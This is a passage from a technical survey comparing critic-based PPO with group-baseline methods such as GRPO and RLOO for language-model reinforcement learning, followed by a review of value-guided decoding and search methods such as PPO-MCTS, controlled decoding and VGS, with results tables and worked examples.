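RLOO leads PPO by as much as 32 points, but most of that gap has little to do with dropping the critic. On Llama, switching from PPO to a plain policy gradient accounts for 20 points, and both methods use a critic. PPO's replies there averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. The second and third rows are a better test of the critic, which at λ = 1 did slightly worse than a moving average that ignores the prompt.

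RLOO's remaining gain comes from using a separate baseline for each prompt and averaging the gradient over several responses. A good critic should also provide a baseline for each prompt, so these results may reflect how poorly that critic was trained. The results also come from short responses, where assigning credit to individual tokens matters less than in long reasoning.

Newer work offers little direct evidence on this comparison. *VRPO* (2025) proposes a stronger critic to counter noisy reward models. It guides the critic with signals from a frozen language model and limits the irrelevant information that reaches its predictions. A critic can average out random noise, but it learns from the same rewards as the policy, so it will also learn any consistent error in the reward model. At λ = 1, even a perfect critic would leave such an error in the expected gradient.

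Large systems have used both critics and group baselines with preference rewards. ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking has a critic, while *DeepSeek-R1* applied GRPO to 66,000 general prompts scored for helpfulness and 12,000 scored for harmlessness. Neither project compared the two approaches on those prompts. A test like Wei and colleagues', with a reward model and a range of batch sizes, would fill the largest gap in this evidence.

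### The head-to-head results together

In most of the comparisons below, the method that performed best is the one the paper introduced. Critics do less well when ordinary PPO and a group method are both only baselines. For example, GRPO outperformed ordinary PPO in the papers on Branching Policy Optimization and TPPO, although those PPO runs may have received little tuning.

The batch column gives responses per policy update unless it says "per prompt". A dash means that no figure is listed.

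| Comparison | Setting | Reward | Batch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and RLOO (Ahmadian and colleagues) | Summaries and dialogue | Learned reward model | – | RLOO ahead by 10 to 32 points |
| PPO and GRPO (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Mathematics | Checked answers | – | GRPO well ahead at λ = 0.95, nearly level at λ = 1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero and DeepSeek's GRPO model | Mathematics and science | Checked answers | 8,192 for PPO | PPO ahead by 0.5 to 1.1 points |
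| PPO and GRPO (Logic-RL) | Logic puzzles | Checked answers | – | PPO clearly ahead |
| VC-PPO and GRPO | AIME, 8,000-token context | Checked answers | – | Critic ahead by 6.1 points |
| VAPO and DAPO | AIME 2024 | Checked answers | 512 for VAPO | Critic ahead by 10 points, or 4 without VAPO's extra loss |
| SAO and GRPO with the same clipping | Mathematics with tools, coding | Checked answers and tests | 128 | Critic ahead by 2.8 to 4.3 points |
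| Li2SAO and GRPO | Mathematics, tool use | Checked answers | – | Li2SAO ahead by 3.4 and 2.8 points |
| BPCO and Dr. GRPO | Mathematics, open-ended prompts | Checked answers, rubrics | Equal | Critic better or level |
| SP3O and GRPO | Mathematics | Checked answers | – | Critic ahead by 6.3 and 2.6 points |
| TPPO and GRPO | Mathematics | Checked answers | 8 per prompt | Critic ahead by 6.2 and 7.4 points |
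| HL-Gauss PPO and DAPO | Mathematics | Checked answers | – | Critic ahead by 2.7 points |
| GenAC, VC-PPO and GRPO | Mathematics | Checked answers | – | Critics ahead by 1.9 and 0.9 points |
| AC2 and GRPO | Olympiad proofs | Pass or fail | – | AC2 ahead with 2.5 times less generation compute |
| Privileged critic and group baseline | Puzzles, code prediction, Sudoku | Automatic checks | 4 or 8 per prompt | Privileged critic ahead on all three |
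| TETHER and group baseline | Four tasks | Automatic checks | – | TETHER ahead on two, level on one, behind on one |
| ReDiPPO and the better of DAPO and GSPO | Mathematics | Checked answers | – | Critic ahead by 0.7 to 1.6 points |
| πPPO and DAPO | Mathematics | Checked answers | – | Critic ahead by 4.1 and 2.3 points |
| SAE and GRPO | Mathematics | Checked answers | – | Critic ahead by 2.9 points; GRPO collapsed |
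| Turn-PPO and GRPO | WebShop, Sokoban | Task rewards | – | Critic slightly ahead on WebShop; GRPO crashed on Sokoban |
| SPPO and GRPO | Mathematics | Checked answers | 1 and 8 per prompt | Prompt-level critic ahead by 1.0 and 0.7 points |
| V0.5 and GRPO | Mathematics | Checked answers | Varies | V0.5 learned faster |
| AsyPPO and GRPO | Mathematics, 14-billion-parameter model | Checked answers | 32 per prompt for AsyPPO | Critics ahead by about 3 points |
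| PPO and GRPO as baselines for Branching Policy Optimization | WebShop, ALFWorld, coding | Task rewards and tests | – | GRPO ahead by 3.9 to 5.8 points |
| PPO and GRPO (Wei and colleagues) | Control | Task rewards | 4 to 65,536 | PPO usually ahead at small batches; GRPO ahead or level in 15 of 18 comparisons at the largest |
| PPO and GRPO (Wei and colleagues) | Mathematics | Checked answers | 4 to 4,096 | PPO ahead at small batches; GRPO ahead or level from 1,024 |
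| PPO and GRPO (Wei and colleagues) | Terminal tasks | Hidden tests | 128 to 2,048 | PPO ahead at 128 and 512, level at 2,048 |
| Batch average and group baseline (Hu and colleagues) | Mathematics | Checked answers | 128 | Within 0.5 points; no critic in either |

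## Using trained value models to guide decoding and search

Developers usually discard the critic after training, but if kept, it can score partial responses as the policy generates them, so that the system continues the promising ones and drops the rest. This search leaves the policy's weights unchanged, whereas tree searches during training compute advantages that are used to update them.

The usual alternatives to value-guided decoding compare finished responses. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. Majority voting returns the most common final answer and needs no scoring model. Both methods generate every response in full, even one that goes wrong in its first few lines.

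A critic is better suited to guiding decoding than a reward model because it learns to score unfinished text. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on summarisation with a learned reward. Guiding a three-billion-parameter model with the reward model raised the average reward from 3.2 to 3.55. Two older methods that train a value model on the policy's own responses raised it to 4.05 and 4.15.

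### How a value changes the next token

Let $V(s,v)$ be the value of prefix $s$ after adding token $v$. Guidance should favor tokens with high values without moving too far from the policy $\pi$, so it chooses the next-token distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\sum_v q(v)\,V(s,v) - \beta\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

A smaller β allows larger departures from the policy. Writing $V$ as $\beta \log e^{V/\beta}$ turns this objective into

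$$\beta \log Z(s) - \beta\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*), \qquad q^*(v) = \frac{\pi(v \mid s)\,e^{V(s,v)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence is zero when $q = q^*$ and positive otherwise, so $q^*$ is the only solution. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, derive the same rule. In practice, the system adds $V/\beta$ to each token's log-probability. The table shows the effect on three tokens.

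| Token | Policy's probability | Value after it | Guided, β = 1 | Guided, β = 0.5 | Guided, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.54 |

As β falls, the most likely token changes from A to B to C. If the critic has overestimated C's value, decoding at β = 0.2 produces a poor token more than half the time, although the policy alone would rarely choose it.

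The rule optimizes only the next token, because an ordinary critic predicts the reward if the unguided policy generates the rest. The best policy for the whole response under a KL penalty requires a different value, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{R/\beta}]$. For a prefix with a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1, this value is 0.86 at β = 0.2, compared with 0.5 from an ordinary critic, because guidance will also improve the later tokens.

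*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that token-by-token sampling with exact values of this kind reproduces the best policy. For pass-or-fail rewards, its framework also covers a simpler case, in which the system multiplies each token's probability by the ordinary value $V(s,v)$. Tokens A, B and C then get probabilities of 0.31, 0.46 and 0.23, which are their shares among responses that eventually succeed. With a perfect critic, every response generated this way would be correct.

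Guiding every token takes a lot of computation. A critic with a standard value head must evaluate the prefix with each candidate appended, so comparing 20 candidates takes 20 evaluations per generated token. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) discusses an alternative output layer that scores all candidates in one pass. Comparing longer blocks of text also saves computation.

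### PPO-MCTS: search with the critic left over from training

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, combined a PPO policy and its critic with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the kind of search used in the Go program AlphaGo. Before writing each token, PPO-MCTS runs up to 50 simulations with four stages:

1. Selection starts at the current prefix and repeatedly follows the token with the highest score, until it reaches a prefix that the search has not evaluated. The score is
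$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')}$$
Here $Q$ is the estimated return after token $a$, $N$ counts visits, $s'$ is the prefix after adding $a$, and $c$ sets how much the search explores.
2. Expansion adds the policy's most likely next tokens below the new prefix.
3. Evaluation takes the critic's value for that prefix, or the actual reward if the response is complete. It generates no continuations.
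4. Backup passes the result to every earlier prefix on the path, updating the visit counts and average values. It also includes the KL penalty for each token.

The system then chooses the next token according to how often the simulations visited it.

Liu and colleagues modified standard MCTS to start each untried token's $Q$ at the parent's value instead of zero. Suppose the root has a value of 0.5, $c$ is 1 and both simulations so far have followed token A, which has a probability of 0.8 and now a $Q$ of 0.3. A's score is 0.3 + 0.8 × 1.73/3 = 0.76. Token B, with a probability of 0.2, scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.73 = 0.85, so the search tries it next. Starting B at zero would give it only 0.35, and the search would return to A. Starting at zero is a much bigger problem with PPO's values, which can be in the tens.

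The tests used learned rewards. The table gives the share of texts with the requested sentiment and the average maximum toxicity over 25 samples per prompt. Best-of-n used 50 samples for sentiment and 20 for toxicity.

| Method | Positive sentiment | Negative sentiment | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO policy | 52.4% | 65.3% | 0.188 |
| Best-of-n, ranked by the critic | 51.5% | 65.6% | 0.178 |
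| PPO-MCTS | 86.7% | 91.1% | 0.124 |

The best-of-n baseline is weak. The critic's picks from 50 samples were no better than single samples, whereas an accurate scorer would fail only on prompts where every sample had the wrong sentiment. PPO-MCTS, as described, can also use the actual reward when it reaches the end of a response. The result shows that search beat ranking by the same critic, but not that search would beat ranking by the reward model.

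The two methods also used different amounts of compute. If the policy and critic are the same size, 50 simulations take about 100 forward passes per token, while generating 50 samples takes roughly 50. Reusing part of the tree for the next token reduces the number of passes, but the simulations still depend on one another, whereas best-of-n can generate its samples in parallel.

The gain was much smaller on helpful and harmless dialogue, where the average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75. Replacing the critic with the reward model lowered the average to 1.70. A version without tree search, which sampled from the policy's top tokens according to the critic's values alone, scored 0.89. That version used the policy's probabilities only to shortlist tokens, so $\pi$ did not restrain its choice among them as it does in the guidance rule.

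Reusing PPO critics became harder as reasoning systems replaced them with group baselines. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) tested a PPO critic on MATH500 as a scorer of complete solutions. It was useful, especially when they averaged its predictions over the whole solution instead of using only the last one, but it was less effective than their own method, RLⱽ. RLⱽ trains the policy to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, using the labeled responses that reinforcement learning already produces.

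However, joint training can harm the policy. When Sareen and colleagues combined it with GRPO, giving verification more weight raised verification accuracy from about 50% to 80% but lowered problem-solving accuracy from about 54% to 35%. With a leave-one-out baseline, the trade-off was much milder.

### Controlled decoding with a separate value model

A value model can also be trained without PPO. Mudgal and colleagues trained one for a frozen language model, so that developers could change the objective without retraining the language model. They used it for token-wise control, which applies the rule derived above, and for block-wise control, which samples $K$ continuations of up to 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest value and repeats.

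When the reward was response length, which is unusually easy to predict from a partial response, block-wise control with six candidates matched best-of-50. When the reward came from a model trained on human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, token-wise control added little, while block-wise control helped substantially but did not match best-of-n. This shortfall may be partly due to the value models, which agreed with human preferences between finished responses 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

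At equal generation budgets, block-wise control did better on the length task than best-of-n applied to a preference-tuned model. The two methods performed equally well on helpfulness when both started from that tuned model and used four candidates.

Block-wise control has practical advantages over best-of-n even when quality is equal. The user can see the first block immediately, whereas best-of-n has to finish every response first. Block-wise control can also combine several value models. Mudgal and colleagues added a length penalty to stop the helpfulness objective from making responses longer, though this reduced the gain in helpfulness.

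### Value-guided search for long reasoning

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied a block-wise search method called VGS to competition mathematics with checked answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million solutions to about 45,000 problems. Models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters wrote the openings of these solutions, and the smallest model completed them from random points. The value model learned to predict whether each solution would be correct, wrong or cut off by the length limit.

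VGS extends each partial solution with two alternative blocks of 4,096 tokens and keeps the half of all blocks with the highest values. With larger budgets, it runs several separate searches to keep the solutions varied. It then chooses the answer by a vote among the finished solutions, weighted by their values. A single overestimate does less harm in this vote than in best-of-n, which picks the solution with the highest value. For example, if three solutions answer 12 with values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and a fourth answers 7 with a value of 0.9, the weighted vote returns 12, while best-of-n returns 7.

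The table gives average accuracy on four competitions. The budget is the number of full-length solutions' worth of text that each method generates.

| Policy | Budget | Majority vote | Value-weighted vote | VGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 256 | 39.7 | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 128 | 50.5 | not listed | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64 | 59.6 | not listed | 61.0 |

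On the smallest model, 3.5 of the 6.0 points gained over majority voting came from weighting finished solutions, and search added the other 2.5. Choosing blocks at random while keeping the weighted vote gave lower accuracy, so the intermediate values helped. But search brought no similar benefit when best-of-n chose the final answer.

The value model has to read every token in a block, and reading a token takes about as many operations as generating one with a model of the same size (see the section on memory and compute). Scoring therefore nearly doubles the arithmetic for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and adds about a tenth for the 14-billion-parameter one, though the running time grows by less than the arithmetic does. Wang and colleagues give a much lower estimate, that scoring adds far less than 1% to the computation, on the grounds that VGS needs a value only at the end of each block.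 Comparing VGS with the weighted vote is fairer, since both use the value model. VGS also shortened responses by 12%.

The gain was smallest on the 14-billion-parameter model, where majority voting beat VGS on AIME 2025 by 67.0% to 59.6%. The value model had learned how often a much weaker model could finish a solution, which may not predict well what the stronger model can do.

### Choosing an agent's next action

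Many agent environments cannot return to an earlier state, so *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) proposes sampling several actions, scoring them with a trained critic and executing only the best. *KARL* (2026) applies value-guided search to agents that search for information. A four-billion-parameter value model chooses between two candidates at each step, and the system combines the results of several runs.

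*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaced the trained critic with an existing language model that compares the proposed actions directly. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which checks the completed task automatically, choosing among eight actions raised Qwen3.6-35B's success rate from 47.5% to 55.2%. K2-Horizon-375B's rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four actions but only to 76.7% with eight.

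The agents took 40% to 50% fewer turns, partly because the selector rejected repeated failed commands. But they used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens, and Bhandari and colleagues did not compare the method with other ways of using those tokens. Each selector can solve more than 80% of these tasks by itself, so running either one alone would probably have solved more. The experiment shows that better choices between actions help an agent, but not that a critic trained on the agent's own results could make those choices.

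### Why more search can make results worse

A larger search makes the value model more likely to badly overestimate at least one candidate. Suppose 32 candidates all have a true value of 0.5, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.71 on average, compared with 0.56 for two candidates. A candidate with a true value of 0.7 can then easily lose to one that the model has overestimated.

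*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) found this kind of failure with seven-billion-parameter models. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower coverage was with value-guided beam search than with independent sampling on MATH problems.

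| Problem difficulty | One finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The comparison favors search, which generated about eight times as much text because it sampled eight candidates per step for every solution it kept. But coverage also favors varied samples, and it doesn't measure whether a method can identify the correct one. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the policy had produced a partial solution that could still succeed, but the value model's ranking eliminated all such solutions at some step.

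*From Correctness to Utility* (2026) also reports that several scorers guided search less accurately as the search budget grew. Its own scorer, which rates how useful a prefix is for reaching the answer, avoided this and reached 78.0% on MATH500 with 100 candidates. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) addresses the problem by accounting for the value model's uncertainty when choosing candidates. On GSM8K, coverage with 16 samples rose from 85.8% to 90.5%.

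Guidance also shifts the generated text away from the value model's training data. In the summarisation experiments of Liu, Li and colleagues, older methods lost reward once the guided policy's KL divergence exceeded 0.4. Their method, IVR, generates new responses guided by the current value model, then retrains the value model on them. At a divergence of 0.8, it reached a reward of about 3.5, while the other methods stayed below 3.2. On dialogue with block-wise search, a second round of training raised the reward from 2.8 to 3.1.

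Retraining the value model cannot correct errors in the reward model, so Liu, Li and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare dialogue responses. IVR's response was rated better than the unguided policy's in 77.5% of comparisons, versus 68.5% for the best older value-guided method.

Small errors in a value model can also add up over a long response. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a policy writes the letters a, b and c at random, and any text without a c is correct. Suppose the value model overestimates every prefix ending in a by 10%. Guided sampling then chooses a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A text of 10,000 letters would have about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many. Guided sampling still produces only correct texts, but they almost never have the mix of a's and b's typical of the policy's own correct texts.

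A value model whose scores reflect a mistake one token late is even less useful, because it gives every candidate for the current token the same score. VGB, a method from Rohatgi and colleagues, can use the late information by sometimes deleting recent text and trying again. It matched the desired distribution better than simpler sampling methods when generating nested brackets and Python test cases.

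### Can a critic that ranks steps poorly guide a search?

Bhandari and colleagues show that guidance cannot lower the expected reward if the selected actions have a non-negative advantage on average over the states that the guided policy visits, even if some individual choices are wrong. If two continuations have true values 0.1 apart, a critic that picks the better one 60% of the time gains an average of 0.01 over a random choice, while one that picks it 52% of the time gains only 0.002. Small gains can accumulate over many choices, but so can losses if the critic is less accurate on the text that guidance produces.

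An ordinary PPO critic will probably be poor at choosing between short steps, since the critics studied in VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) and TPPO (Wang et al.) performed close to chance at comparing steps or tracking value changes.

Longer blocks are easier to rank because their true values can differ more. In the VGS experiments, accuracy was highest with blocks of 4,096 tokens and fell when the search compared shorter ones. The more frequent pruning that comes with shorter blocks may also have made the solutions less varied. Sareen and colleagues' PPO critic was useful for scoring whole solutions even though it had not been trained specifically for ranking.

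A critic left over from training on long reasoning is therefore most likely to help by weighting votes among finished solutions. It may also help choose between long blocks, but the VGS results support this only for a value model trained separately on millions of solutions. PPO-MCTS succeeded at the token level with an ordinary critic, but on short texts with learned rewards and many simulations per token.
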